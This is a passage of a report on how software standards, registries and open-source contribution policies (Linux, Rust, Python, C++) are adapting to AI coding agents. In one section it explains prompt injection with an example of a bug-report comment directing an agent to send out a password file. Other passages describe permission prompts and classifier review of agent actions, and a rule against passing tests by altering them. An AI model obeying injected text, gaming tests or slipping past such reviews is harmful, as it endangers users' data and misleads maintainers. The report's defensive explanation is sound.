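# How software infrastructure standards are adapting to AI coding agents

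## What infrastructure standards are and which assumptions coding agents break

An infrastructure standard is a shared rule that much software depends on. Examples include the JavaScript language specification and the policies of package registries, which are public services such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python) from which programs download reusable code. A tool's default settings can also work as a standard if enough people use the tool. Engineers wrote most of these rules over several decades and assumed, usually without needing to say so, that programmers and users would be human.

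Coding agents now work under the same rules. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes software over many steps with little human input. Two of the best known are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. The user describes a result in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits code, runs commands, checks the output and tries again. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and found that each prompt led to about ten such actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. These tools have spread quickly. The software company JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, and its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly.

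### Who decides what

A language committee decides what counts as a valid program and what that program does when it runs. In Python, someone writes a Python Enhancement Proposal, other developers argue over it, and an elected Steering Council of five accepts or rejects it. An accepted change goes out in a yearly release. Developers can ignore that release until a library they need drops support for older versions.

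The operators of a package registry decide who may publish code, under which name and with what proof of identity. *Modern Software Registries are a Trust Service* (Holterhoff, 2026) describes early registries as open catalogues where anyone could publish, names went to whoever claimed them first, and users judged for themselves whether to trust a package. Operators can tighten the rules by announcing a date after which the registry will reject uploads that don't comply.

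Browser vendors, chiefly Google, Apple and Mozilla, decide what a web page can do on a user's machine. They write many of their specifications together at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which cannot make browsers ship them. In November 2025, Anssi Kostiainen, presenting the work of W3C's machine learning groups, said the average time from idea to shipping was about six years, according to the minutes in W3C's *AI Agents and The Web* (2025). The groups' work began in 2018, followed by a workshop in 2020 and a formal working group in 2021. In 2025, Kostiainen was still answering "soon" to people who asked when they could use the results.

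Operating-system makers such as Apple and Microsoft decide which files, devices and network connections a program can access, and when the user has to agree. Developers usually encounter these decisions when an update makes a working program ask for a permission it never needed before.

Protocol bodies define how machines communicate. The largest for the internet is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where a working group refines a draft until its participants reach rough consensus. Nobody has to implement the result. The IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) describes the earliest stage of this process, a side meeting on agents that two participants held at an IETF gathering in Montreal, with 125 people in the room and about as many online. The two brought a trial charter for a possible working group and pointed people to a mailing list. According to the post, this work belongs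 at the IETF rather than inside one company because a standard shaped by many vendors is usually adopted more widely than one vendor's design.

### Three sources of force

Developers follow formal specifications to keep their software compatible with other software. Nobody enforces the JavaScript specification, but a browser that interprets the language differently breaks websites and loses users. Project maintainers can enforce their rules by closing contributions that ignore them, and a registry can enforce its rules by refusing uploads. A vendor's default takes effect without agreement or enforcement because many people never open the settings.

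Claude Code is an example of how a single default can affect many developers. In March 2026, when Anthropic introduced auto mode, the tool still asked for approval before every file write and every shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In August the company made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. JetBrains estimated that about 39% of professional developers worldwide were using Claude Code at work that summer.

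Within about five months, Anthropic changed the default for whether a sizeable fraction of the world's programmers see a command before it runs. Users can switch back, and some will. A published standard advising agents to ask first would have had little effect on that default unless Anthropic had chosen to adopt it. A company can also change its own default without the horizontal review that a W3C specification goes through, in which outside reviewers check the design for security, privacy, accessibility and internationalisation.

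### One task, from repository to patch

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an open-source Python library that misreads dates.

The agent begins with the repository, which holds the project's code and its history. Some projects now keep a file there, often named AGENTS.md, with instructions for agents, such as how to run the tests or which parts to leave alone. The maintainers write the file, but the agent's vendor decides whether the agent loads it. In July 2026 such files were still uncommon in the most heavily used software. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found them in 353 of 5,682 repositories, or 6.21%.

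Even reading is risky for a coding agent, because a language model receives its user's request and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell an instruction from a passage that merely looks like one. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material an AI system reads so that the system follows the attacker's instructions. For example, a comment in a bug report might tell the agent to copy a password file to some address before running the tests. The agent may do this, even though a human reader would find the request odd.

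The tests need a missing package, so the agent installs it with pip, Python's standard installer. PyPI's rules determined who could publish under that package's name. pip's maintainers determine which version it installs, by default the newest compatible one. Many installers also let a package run its author's code during installation.

When the agent edits the date-handling code, Python's language rules, which the Steering Council oversees, determine whether the new code is valid. Whether the agent must ask before saving it depends on the vendor's default setting.

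When the agent runs the result, the operating system's rules determine what it can access. On most desktop systems, a command has the permissions of the person who started it, so it can read nearly anything that person can, including stored keys and private documents. A sandbox would reduce this access by limiting which files, network addresses and programs a process can reach, but someone has to turn it on, again often the agent's vendor.

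To check a date format, the agent opens a web page. W3C and other web standards bodies define how the page works, and the browser vendor keeps one site's scripts away from another site's data. But the page is designed for people to look at, and the W3C minutes describe browser agents that take a screenshot and send it to a remote server for interpretation. The agent can get the information more directly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used protocol, started by Anthropic, that lets AI systems call outside tools. A service lists its functions, describing each one and the inputs it needs. The agent picks one, sends the inputs and gets data back. The agent reads this data as text, so the data can carry an injected instruction, just as a web page can. If the service requires a login, the agent needs some of its user's authority, and the IETF post lists how to limit that authority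 as an open question.

Last, the agent submits its patch as a pull request, a proposed change that the library's maintainers can accept or reject. In their contribution policy, the maintainers may ask the sender to disclose that an agent wrote the code, or they may forbid such code altogether.

### Four assumptions under strain

The oldest of the four assumptions is that a person wrote the code. Git, the system most projects use to track changes, stores an author's name and email address with every commit (a saved change), and maintainers assume the name belongs to someone who can answer questions. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 started with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. That came to 110 million in one month, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). GitHub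 counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share is higher. *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that GitHub also counts pull requests rather than lines of code, and that its activity totals don't measure software quality.

Developers' own estimates are similar. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), respondents estimated that agents had fully written about 47% of their work code from the previous month, and that they had written about 27% themselves with no AI help. These figures are rough because they rely on memory and were sorted into broad bands. In April, Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75%, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

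AI use appears much lower in the packages that other software depends on. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* counted commits with an explicit AI marker, such as a line crediting an AI tool as co-author, and found that their share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. A broader census, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), found that commits credited to AI rose from 1.6% of activity in the projects it followed, excluding bots, in December 2025 to 6.7% three months later. Part of the gap with GitHub's 40% may be real, because established projects probably adopt agents more slowly. In *Agentic Very Much!*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found adoption more than twice as high in new GitHub projects as in their earlier, general sample. Another part of the gap comes from undeclared AI use. The analyst firm RedMonk concedes that its own count of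 such markers cannot detect AI-written code that people submit as their own.

Nearly all the growth in the critical packages came from commits with markers declaring an AI tool's assistance. The share of commits made by autonomous agents under their own names barely changed, from 0.40% at the start of the year to 0.41% at the end. Git's author field therefore still mostly holds a person's name, but it has become a less reliable guide to who or what wrote the code.

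Reviewers have long treated polished work as a sign of effort. Tidy code with tests and a clear explanation took time, so a volunteer maintainer could assume that the sender understood the change and might stay to maintain it. *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026) explains that the Rust language project has written rules partly because this inference no longer holds. There is similar evidence from companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviewers at those firms could ask the colleague who submitted a change, while an open-source maintainer often has only the patch.

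Installation rules rely on a person reviewing a package before it is installed. Holterhoff writes that developers historically decided in their heads whether to depend on a package, after looking at the documentation and perhaps the maintainer's reputation. Some installations skipped this review even before coding agents arrived, since ordinary build servers have installed updates unattended for years. When attackers compromised LiteLLM, a Python package, the bad release was available for only a few hours but was downloaded more than 119,000 times because automated systems installed the latest version. Holterhoff does not say that coding agents were responsible. But a build server normally installs packages that a person once put on a list, while a coding agent can also choose which packages to install, without a person making that decision.

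The remaining assumption is that a program acts with its user's knowledge. Operating systems and browsers generally treat what a program does as what its user wanted, and they ask for permission when the stakes are high. Permission prompts seem to be a weak check in Claude Code, where users approve 97% of them, by Anthropic's count, and many turn them off. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, according to company figures reported by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 in *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*. New users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

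A high approval rate could just mean that most requests are harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment, which 华尔街见闻 also describes. A research supplier recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier stopped the same commands 89% of the time. Testers who had already seen more than 50 prompts caught only about 5%. The human figure may be too low, because Anthropic had a product change to justify and testers on a borrowed machine have less to lose than developers on their own, but those reasons less easily explain why testers caught fewer commands after seeing more prompts.

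However, users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This fits the division of labour in Anthropic's session data, where users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A user may know that the agent is fixing a date bug but not know which package it installed along the way. Yet the existing rules mostly require the user's consent at the level of the package, the file and the command.

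## Rules for machine-written contributions to Linux, Rust and Python

Linux, Rust and Python all accept some code that coding agents write, and all three require a person to take responsibility for it. They differ on whether that person must disclose the agent's part in it. Rust made disclosure compulsory in August 2026, while Python only encourages it. At the start of the year, Linux required a tag on every AI-assisted patch, but it dropped the tag in the autumn after months of argument about whether the tag was useful.

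### Linux and the human signature

Linux is the kernel, or core, of the operating system on most servers and on every Android phone. A developer who wants to change it emails a patch to the maintainers of the relevant part and copies a public mailing list. Others comment, the developer sends revised versions, and once a maintainer is satisfied, they apply the patch to their own copy of the code. Every nine or ten weeks Linus Torvalds, who started the project and still leads it, opens a two-week merge window and merges the changes maintainers have collected. Developers then fix bugs over a series of weekly release candidates.

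Every patch to Linux needs a "Signed-off-by" line with the sender's name and email address. By adding it, the sender agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), which the project adopted in 2004, while the company SCO was claiming in court that Linux contained code from its Unix system. The sender certifies that they wrote the patch and may submit it under the project's licence, that they based it on earlier work whose licence allows this, or that they are passing on, unchanged, a patch from someone who certified the same. Each maintainer who forwards the patch adds another such line, so the history shows how it reached Torvalds.

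An AI system can't make that legal promise. In December 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin posted rules that followed a consensus at that year's Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of senior kernel developers. Levin's *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation* barred agents from adding Signed-off-by lines and made the human submitter responsible for reviewing the generated code, checking its licensing and signing it. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, wrote that he would apply the change unless someone objected strongly, and about two weeks later he reported that no one had.

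The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* now also includes a procedure for agents that look for bugs. An agent must try to reproduce any non-trivial bug, write a fix, build and test it, and state what it could not test. The document explains that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. The agent must then stop and leave the result for a person to review, and it "must never send anything itself".

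Git does not enforce the signature rule. An agent, like a person, can use Git's option to add the Signed-off-by line automatically, with whatever name the machine's owner has configured. The rule is followed only if the agent reads and obeys the kernel's documentation, or if its user notices that it didn't.

### The dispute over the Assisted-by tag

In his rules, Levin also asked contributors to add a second line, "Assisted-by", naming the agent and its model version. The stated purpose was to track AI's changing role in kernel development. Many contributors probably never heard of the requirement. At the end of March, Corbet's *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst* (2026) noted that the kernel's main guide to submitting patches did not mention it, and added a pointer.

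On 1 July Christian Brauner, who maintains part of the kernel's file-system code, proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM" (large language model). He argued that naming models gave proprietary software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little or no useful information. According to a reply by Chehab (2026) in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, Theodore Ts'o, another long-standing developer, agreed that the name should be optional, because some developers use unreleased models whose names aren't public. A maintainer of the networking code had gone further, telling the mailing list about a script that deleted the tags from incoming patches so that at least that part of the history would be "ads-free".

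Corbet prepared Brauner's change three weeks later but hesitated to apply it. In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026), he wrote that setting such a policy was not his role and that he wanted a consensus first. He also asked whether the shorter tag would end the stripping, which seemed to him to undermine the whole policy. By early September the kernel's text had the new wording.

Other developers wanted to abolish the tag. Jeff Layton, who also works on file systems, sent a patch that removed the attribution section, arguing that the data was flawed and that nobody had said clearly what it was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, asked him not to remove it. Kroah-Hartman wanted only a "signal" that would let him review the patch accordingly, and did not care which model a developer had used. Other reviewers also used disclosure to decide how to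 review a patch and how soon.

Reviewers need that signal before the patch is merged, but it isn't obvious why it should stay in the project's permanent history. In *Re: coding-assistants*, Laurent Pinchart (2026) suggested putting it in the cover letter (the email that introduces a set of patches) or in a part of the patch email that Git discards. He pointed to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many servers, which requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids them to record it in a tag. Brauner preferred to drop the kernel-wide rule and let the maintainers of each part of the kernel set their own. One participant objected to both ideas, arguing that a standard tag is much easier to see and search for than a vague paragraph. Another asked how much AI help should require the tag, since the same label would appear on a patch that a model wrote from one prompt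 and one that a developer carefully checked.

The tag also depended on contributors' honesty. According to the networking maintainer, the patches that most need the tag come from inexperienced developers who trust a model's output, and they tend to leave it out because they are ashamed or want full credit. Another developer added that a maintainer who suspects AI use can't prove it if the sender denies it, so the rule penalises people who disclose. The reply was that people who hide AI use after being told to disclose it lose trust, and kernel development relies largely on trust. That is probably true of regular contributors, but someone who sends a single patch has little trust to lose.

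The maintainers settled the matter at their next summit, in Prague on 8 October, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Levin, who wrote the original rule, also wrote the patch to remove it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the 18,533 commits in version 7.3, up to its seventh release candidate, had the tag, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind and supported removal. Pinchart still thought the project needed clear expectations about AI, even if some contributors ignored them. Torvalds replied that the project would not make "stupid rules" about which tools people can use, and that developers should understand their code however they wrote it. He was arguing against a ban on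 tools, which a disclosure rule does not impose. By early November the kernel's published documentation no longer had an attribution section.

Slashdot's headline is overstated. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and they agreed that this information should move to the cover letter, according to a summit report by the news site LWN that the blog LPAR quotes in *Corporate Linux* (2026). The kernel also has separate guidelines on tool-generated content, which its developers strengthened because an earlier draft would not have let maintainers act forcefully enough against large volumes of poor contributions.

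The LPAR blog objects that when someone finds a serious defect, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused it. Cover letters remain in the mailing-list archive, but a developer who traces a bug through Git won't see them. A tag on a tenth of commits could not have settled the question for most defects either. The blog also argues that if nobody can tell which parts people wrote, Linux's licence will become unenforceable in the United States, where purely AI-generated work gets no copyright. This seems exaggerated, because developers wrote most of the kernel's roughly 31 million lines before coding agents existed.

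### Rust's conditions for generated code

Contributors to Rust's main repository, which holds the compiler and standard library, submit changes as GitHub pull requests. A reviewer discusses and approves each one, and an automated system runs the full test suite before merging it. The policy that five Rust teams adopted in August covers only this repository. Nelson, who drafted it, summarises it as letting contributors use an LLM to "answer questions, analyze, distill, refine, check, suggest, review", "but not to create". Contributors must disclose machine translation, trivial changes, bugs they found with an LLM and LLM reviews of other people's work, but not uses that no reviewer will see.

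The policy still allows some generated code, under conditions stricter than those for human work:

- The author must disclose it and arrange the change in advance, and only reviewers who have volunteered for LLM-written changes need to look at it.
- It must come with tests, however hard they are to write.
- It must stay out of documentation and of the compiler's error messages.
- It must not touch soundness-critical code unless the author is already an expert in that area, and even then the policy strongly discourages it.

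Soundness is Rust's guarantee that ordinary code can't corrupt memory. A mistake in the compiler or library code that upholds this guarantee could undermine it for every program that relies on that code.

A reviewer may close a pull request that breaks these rules without debate, and should then direct the author to a mentoring channel. Reviewers don't have to work out whether an LLM wrote something. If they doubt an author's denial, they report it privately to moderators, and they can't treat writing style as evidence.

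Nelson's reasons mostly concern reviewers' time. The repository had 1,281 open pull requests when the policy came out, and it has long had more people wanting to write code than willing to review it. Much of a reviewer's work is deciding whether a change is a good idea, which faster coding does not speed up. Some contributors also pasted reviewers' comments into an LLM and pasted its answers back, so reviewers could not tell whether they were talking to a person. Before the policy, moderators worked from unpublished notes, and newcomers had their work closed under rules they could not have known.

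Rival proposals were filed as numbers 3950 and 3959 in Rust's formal request for comments (RFC) process. Nelson writes that Rust could adopt neither a complete ban nor a rule that treats AI like any other tool, because the project decides by consensus and has no consensus on AI. Some members find the tools valuable, and others consider any use unacceptable because of the harm they think AI does to society and the climate. Adopting the text required 30-person approvals, which Nelson calls a "nightmare", so the text includes provisions that make it easier to amend.

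In the forum thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* (2026), a contributor with more than 100 pull requests over a decade objected that the policy creates "a presumption of inferiority" around AI-assisted work instead of judging it on its merits. The contributor said that LLMs had improved their contributions, and was insulted when a request for review ended up in the mentoring channel. Another participant replied by asking them not to create code with LLMs for now, while the project runs experiments and prepares a survey of maintainers and recent contributors.

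The objection seems fair for someone with that record. Reviewers can't tell from a polished patch whether its author understands it, but they can look up the author's past work. The policy's rule on soundness already makes an exception for expertise, and Rust could extend that exception to other code while still requiring disclosure.

Others in the thread asked about accessibility, including one person who has repetitive strain injury in both wrists and uses AI autocompletion to type less. The policy treats autocompletion like any other LLM output, so even trivial completions require disclosure. A participant explaining the policy conceded that this was "probably overboard". The same person would allow speech-to-text without disclosure, although the policy does not mention it directly.

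### Python's reliance on the submitter

Changes to CPython, the standard implementation of Python, also arrive as pull requests on GitHub, where a member of the core team reviews and merges them. The project's 2026 guidelines apply to all of its GitHub repositories and make submitters responsible for the content, whether or not AI helped. Disclosing AI use is "appreciated (though not required)", according to *Updated guidelines for using AI tools when contributing to CPython* (2026). Submitters should be able to explain a change in their own words if a maintainer asks.

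Contributors may not make a failing test pass by altering or bypassing an existing test, or by removing a wanted feature. Maintainers can check this without knowing who wrote the code, because the altered test appears in the patch. They may close any unproductive pull request, whether or not AI was involved, and may block people who keep opening them.

In the thread *I am concerned about LLM code in Python*, a member of the Python team argued that stricter disclosure would not work because reviewers can't trust contributors to disclose AI use and have to assume that every pull request involved it. To be sure that none did, the project would have to close public contributions and vet its own developers' tools, which the team member called unreasonable. The same person treats any pull request as possibly adversarial, a habit they trace to the backdoor discovered in 2024 in xz, a compression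 library that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust before inserting the hidden code.

Nelson also accepts that parts of Rust's policy are unenforceable, but defends the disclosure rule because it is clear and lets moderators act on what someone did without guessing at motives. If a Rust contributor admits halfway through a review that an agent wrote the patch, moderators can point to a broken rule. The same contributor would have broken no rule in Python, so the reviewer would have to show that the patch is bad or that the contributor can't explain it.

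### Comparison with an outright ban

Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. Its council cited copyright risk, code quality and ethical concerns, according to *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS). NetBSD, another operating system, classes LLM output as "tainted code" and requires written approval from its core developers to add it. Posch (2026) writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI-generated contributions, but gives no count.

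| | Linux | Rust (main repository) | Python | Gentoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code | Allowed | Allowed under strict conditions | Allowed | Banned |
| Disclosure | Expected in the cover letter; no tag since autumn 2026 | Compulsory, with an exemption for private use | Welcome but optional | None to make, since the ban is complete |
| Who answers for the patch | The person who signs it off | The author, who must understand it | The submitter | The contributor |
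| Extra duties for AI-assisted work | Agents must test bug fixes and may not sign or send them | Advance arrangement, tests, limits on soundness-critical code | None beyond the rules for all patches | Does not apply |
| Main sanction | Maintainers ignore or reject the patch | Reviewers close the request; moderators handle concealment | Maintainers close the request and block repeat offenders | Developers reject the contribution |

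Bans and disclosure rules both depend on contributors telling the truth about their tools, so a ban is no easier to enforce. But Gentoo's ban spares its reviewers from deciding how closely to check a patch that is openly AI-written.

### If an agent submitted harmful code

Each project relies on reviewers to catch harmful patches before they are merged, and sometimes they do. In October Torvalds posted a set of patches in which Claude Code had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction. According to Slashdot, reviewers found a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations run in a certain order, and raised concerns about how the code freed memory. But a patch from the head of the project attracts far more attention than one from a stranger.

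Rust's extra rules would probably catch more accidents than attacks. Required tests expose honest mistakes, but an attacker can write tests that pass. An attacker can also avoid the advance arrangement and the limits on soundness-critical code by claiming to have written the patch by hand.

If the code has already gone in, the maintainers can remove it and take action against whoever submitted it. Linux did this in 2021, when Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting patches from the University of Minnesota because researchers there had deliberately sent flawed ones. Developers also reviewed the university's earlier contributions again. Such a sanction works on people and institutions with reputations to protect, but it would have meant little to Jia Tan, whose real identity remains unknown. An agent could presumably help an attacker maintain several such personas at once.

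None of the three projects has a sanction that applies to the agent or its vendor. Suppose one version of a model tends to introduce the same subtle flaw, and hundreds of developers use it in good faith. Blocking one developer would change little, and the maintainers would need a list of the other patches the model helped write. The original Assisted-by tag, which included the model version, could have supplied part of that list. The kernel lost the version information when it adopted the shorter wording, a few months before it dropped the tag.

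### Compliance and review load

The 10% figure for Linux is the best available measure of compliance with any of these rules, but there is no reliable count of AI-assisted commits to compare it with. Lorenzo Stoakes, a lead reviewer of the kernel's memory-management code, said AI-written work was "pretty much half of what I see, if not more", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* (2026). He was describing submissions to one part of the kernel, while the 10% covers accepted commits across all of it, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap fits the maintainers' belief that many people left the tag out. Few people seem to have used the tag data that did exist. When an early 7.3 release candidate was unusually large in September, Torvalds jokingly blamed AI, and nobody checked the tags to see whether he was right,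 according to Constantin's *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (2026).

The load on Linux reviewers has grown. Stoakes stopped reviewing memory-management patches in November because of the volume of poor AI patches and the shortage of people to deal with them. In August the networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski described his team as "completely overwhelmed", in a message quoted on social media by davidgerard. With funding and access from Meta, Kicinski's team now uses several leading models to review every patch, which filters out some of the problems that the models invent. The merge window for version 7.4 was the busiest on record, with 19,671 commits, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Torvalds thought AI might not be the only cause. Developers may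 also want their work in 7.4 because they expect it to receive long-term support.

Some of the extra work is useful. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports that Torvalds found the many AI-assisted fixes in the second release candidate of Linux 7.4 encouraging. But he receives patches after maintainers have filtered them, and Stoakes was one of those maintainers.

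Rust's 1,281 open pull requests are a baseline for measuring the policy's effect, but a lower number next year would be hard to interpret. Reviewers can now close requests that break the policy without debating them, so the queue could shrink even if reviewers had no more time for the rest. Nelson wants to know whether people who use LLMs are learning and contributing again. That would be a better test of a policy meant to protect a community of experts.

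## Changes to programming languages and their tools

A group that advises on the direction of C++ has considered what coding agents need from the language. It asked for better examples for AI models to learn from, clearer library interfaces, and compilers that agents can query. It proposed no change to the syntax.

### The C++ committee's advice on AI

WG21, a working group of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), writes the C++ standard. Participants propose changes in numbered papers, which subgroups discuss and often send back for revision. The Directions Group, which recommends priorities to WG21, consists of a few experienced participants who serve by invitation, according to *Learning about C++ Direction Setting*. They include Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++. The group set out its views on AI in *Strategic Direction for AI in C++* (P4023R0; Garland, McKenney and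 colleagues, 2026).

Part of the paper covers AI use in the committee's own work. It makes the human author the "intelligence of record", responsible for everything in a proposal, much as the Linux kernel's signature rule does. Authors may use AI for research, for summarising unfamiliar subjects and for checking consistency. They should not use it to write core design proposals or normative wording, the binding text of the standard, unless a person rigorously verifies the result. AI agents may not attend or record meetings, because of risks to privacy and intellectual property.

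Garland and colleagues describe a "Garbage In, Garbage Out" problem in the C++ code that AI models write. The models learned from code in the 1998 and 2003 versions of the language, from compiler makers' own dialects and from unsafe examples online, so they reproduce those habits. They ask open-source groups and academics to build a public collection of modern C++ that people have checked and sorted by field, modelled on ImageNet, the labelled set of pictures that helped computer vision advance. For example, the collection would favour std::span over a bare pointer, which holds only a memory address. A span also holds the length of the data, so a program can check that an access stays within it.

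The paper also says that agents struggle with "hidden intent". In C++, the call foo(x) may or may not change x, and a reader can't tell without finding the definition of foo or querying a compiler. The group wants tools that display this information beside the call, and compilers that can be queried about argument types and modern usage, possibly through MCP. It advises library designers to write interfaces that people can easily understand, since these also help agents.

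The reaction on the committee's public proposals list was small and mostly unfriendly. Johnston (2026) agreed with the diagnosis but thought it understated the problem. Johnston wrote that good reference sites block AI search tools, so Claude ends up reading posts by confused people asking for help, and proposed letting AI companies train on the copyrighted text of the standard. One participant replied that nobody had investigated whether copyright was the obstacle, and others wanted nothing to do with AI. Petr (2026) considered the matter outside the working group's scope and pointed out that AI companies could probably buy the licences.

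Johnston also noticed that Claude writes more modern C++ when asked to. If that is generally true, AI companies could fix part of the problem by changing their models' defaults, without a new corpus or a licence.

WG21's (2026) list of papers up to late October contains no revision of P4023 and no other title that mentions AI or agents. Agents may still have motivated some of the other papers, and some proposals would affect the code agents write either way. In July, *Effect Sets* proposed generalising noexcept, which marks a C++ function as throwing no exceptions. Stroustrup and a colleague have drafted wording for two safety profiles, sets of extra restrictions on C++ code that a compiler can enforce.

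### Features that suit agents

Programmers outside the committee have gone further and asked what a language designed for agents would look like. *A Language For Agents* (Ronacher, 2026) gives one of the most detailed answers. Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, draws mainly on experience of working with agents. He suggests judging a language by how many edits and attempts an agent needs for common tasks.

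Much of Ronacher's advice concerns local reasoning, the ability to understand a piece of code without reading the rest of the program. An agent usually has only a few files loaded and finds others by searching for text. Go helps because its code normally names the package a function or type comes from at each use, as in context.Context. Aliases make the search harder because the same thing appears under several names. Macros hide the code that will run because they generate it during compilation.

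Static types let a compiler check, before the program runs, that each function receives the kind of data it expects. When programmers write the types out, an agent can also read them directly. Many modern languages infer types automatically, and editors then display them using a separate program called a language server. Ronacher finds that agents often don't start one. Leaving types out made sense when writing them was laborious, but an agent can write them with almost no effort, and they make code easier to review.

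When code has one canonical format, a tool can lay out every file the same way. An agent's edit then changes few lines beyond the ones that matter, so a reviewer has less to read. Ronacher would also choose a syntax in which code rarely needs rearranging. He reports that agents often get indentation wrong in small edits, which is a problem in Python, where indentation is part of the code's meaning.

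An agent reads each compiler error and acts on it, so a message that gives the line, the expected type and a likely fix can save several attempts. Ronacher wants one command that checks everything and gives a clear pass or fail. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with static types, often lets a program run even when its type check fails, and an agent can mistake the successful run for proof that the code is correct.

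### A hidden side effect

An effect is anything a function does besides computing its result, such as reading the clock or writing to a database. Suppose an online shop's code contains this Python function:

```
def coupon_discount(code):
    coupon = db.find(code)
    db.mark_used(code)
    return coupon.percent
```

A developer asks an agent to show customers the discounted price before they pay. The agent searches for "discount", finds a line on the checkout page that calls coupon_discount, and adds the same call to the preview page. Its test checks the displayed price and passes. But coupon_discount also marks the coupon as used, so after the preview calls it, the checkout page rejects the coupon when the customer tries to pay.

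The agent could have avoided this by opening the function. In a large program, however, the write might be several calls further down, and neither the function's name nor its signature (the line declaring its inputs and result) gives any reason to look. A signature in the style Ronacher proposes would provide one:

```
fn coupon_discount(code: Code) -> Percent
    needs { database.write }
```

The agent can now read in one line that requesting the discount changes the database. The preview function isn't marked as making changes, so a checking tool flags its new call to the discount function. The agent can then write a separate function that only looks up the percentage.

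In Ronacher's experiments, a missing marker produces only a warning, and the code formatter adds the marker to the calling function. That keeps the signatures accurate and makes the new effect visible in the patch, but an agent that runs the formatter without reading its output would still ship the bug. A compiler could prevent this by rejecting database writes in the preview function until a person allows them.

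Explicit markers also make tests more reliable. If a function declares that it needs the time and random numbers, an agent can supply a fixed time and a predictable sequence of numbers, so the test gives the same result on every run.

The makers of Elixir, a language for web services, present immutability as another way to avoid surprises. Dashbit's *Why Elixir is the best language for AI* gives the example of a program that fetches a project's manager and then updates the project's version. In many languages, the update could silently change the manager too. In Elixir, a function can't change a value it receives, so it has to return a new one. Immutability protects data in memory, but it would not have protected the coupon, because an Elixir function can still write to a database without declaring it.

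### New languages and the advantage of training data

Ronacher first expected the huge amount of existing code to entrench today's languages, but now expects agents to lead to more new ones. A new language used to need a large collection of libraries before anyone would adopt it. Now a developer can ask an agent to port a library from another language. Ronacher, for example, had an agent write a JavaScript version of an Ethernet driver that already existed in Rust, C and Go.

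Ronacher accepts that agents do far better in languages that were common in their training data, but thinks tools and stability also matter. Agents do passably in Zig, a young language that changes often, if they have the right documentation. Swift has plenty of training data, yet agents struggle with the tools for building Apple apps. A new language could reduce its disadvantage by borrowing familiar syntax.

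The C++ paper shows that more training data isn't purely an advantage, because much of it may teach outdated habits. Dashbit argues that ten-year-old Elixir examples still work because the language has stayed at version 1 since 2014. A new language would have no bad examples at first, but it would also have almost no good ones.

Porting also has a drawback that Ronacher's essay doesn't discuss. When the maintainers of the original library fix a security flaw, the port doesn't receive the fix unless someone notices and asks for it. Porting may still be acceptable for a small driver, but it would be a bad choice for a cryptography library, which a new language needs early.

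### Measured differences between languages

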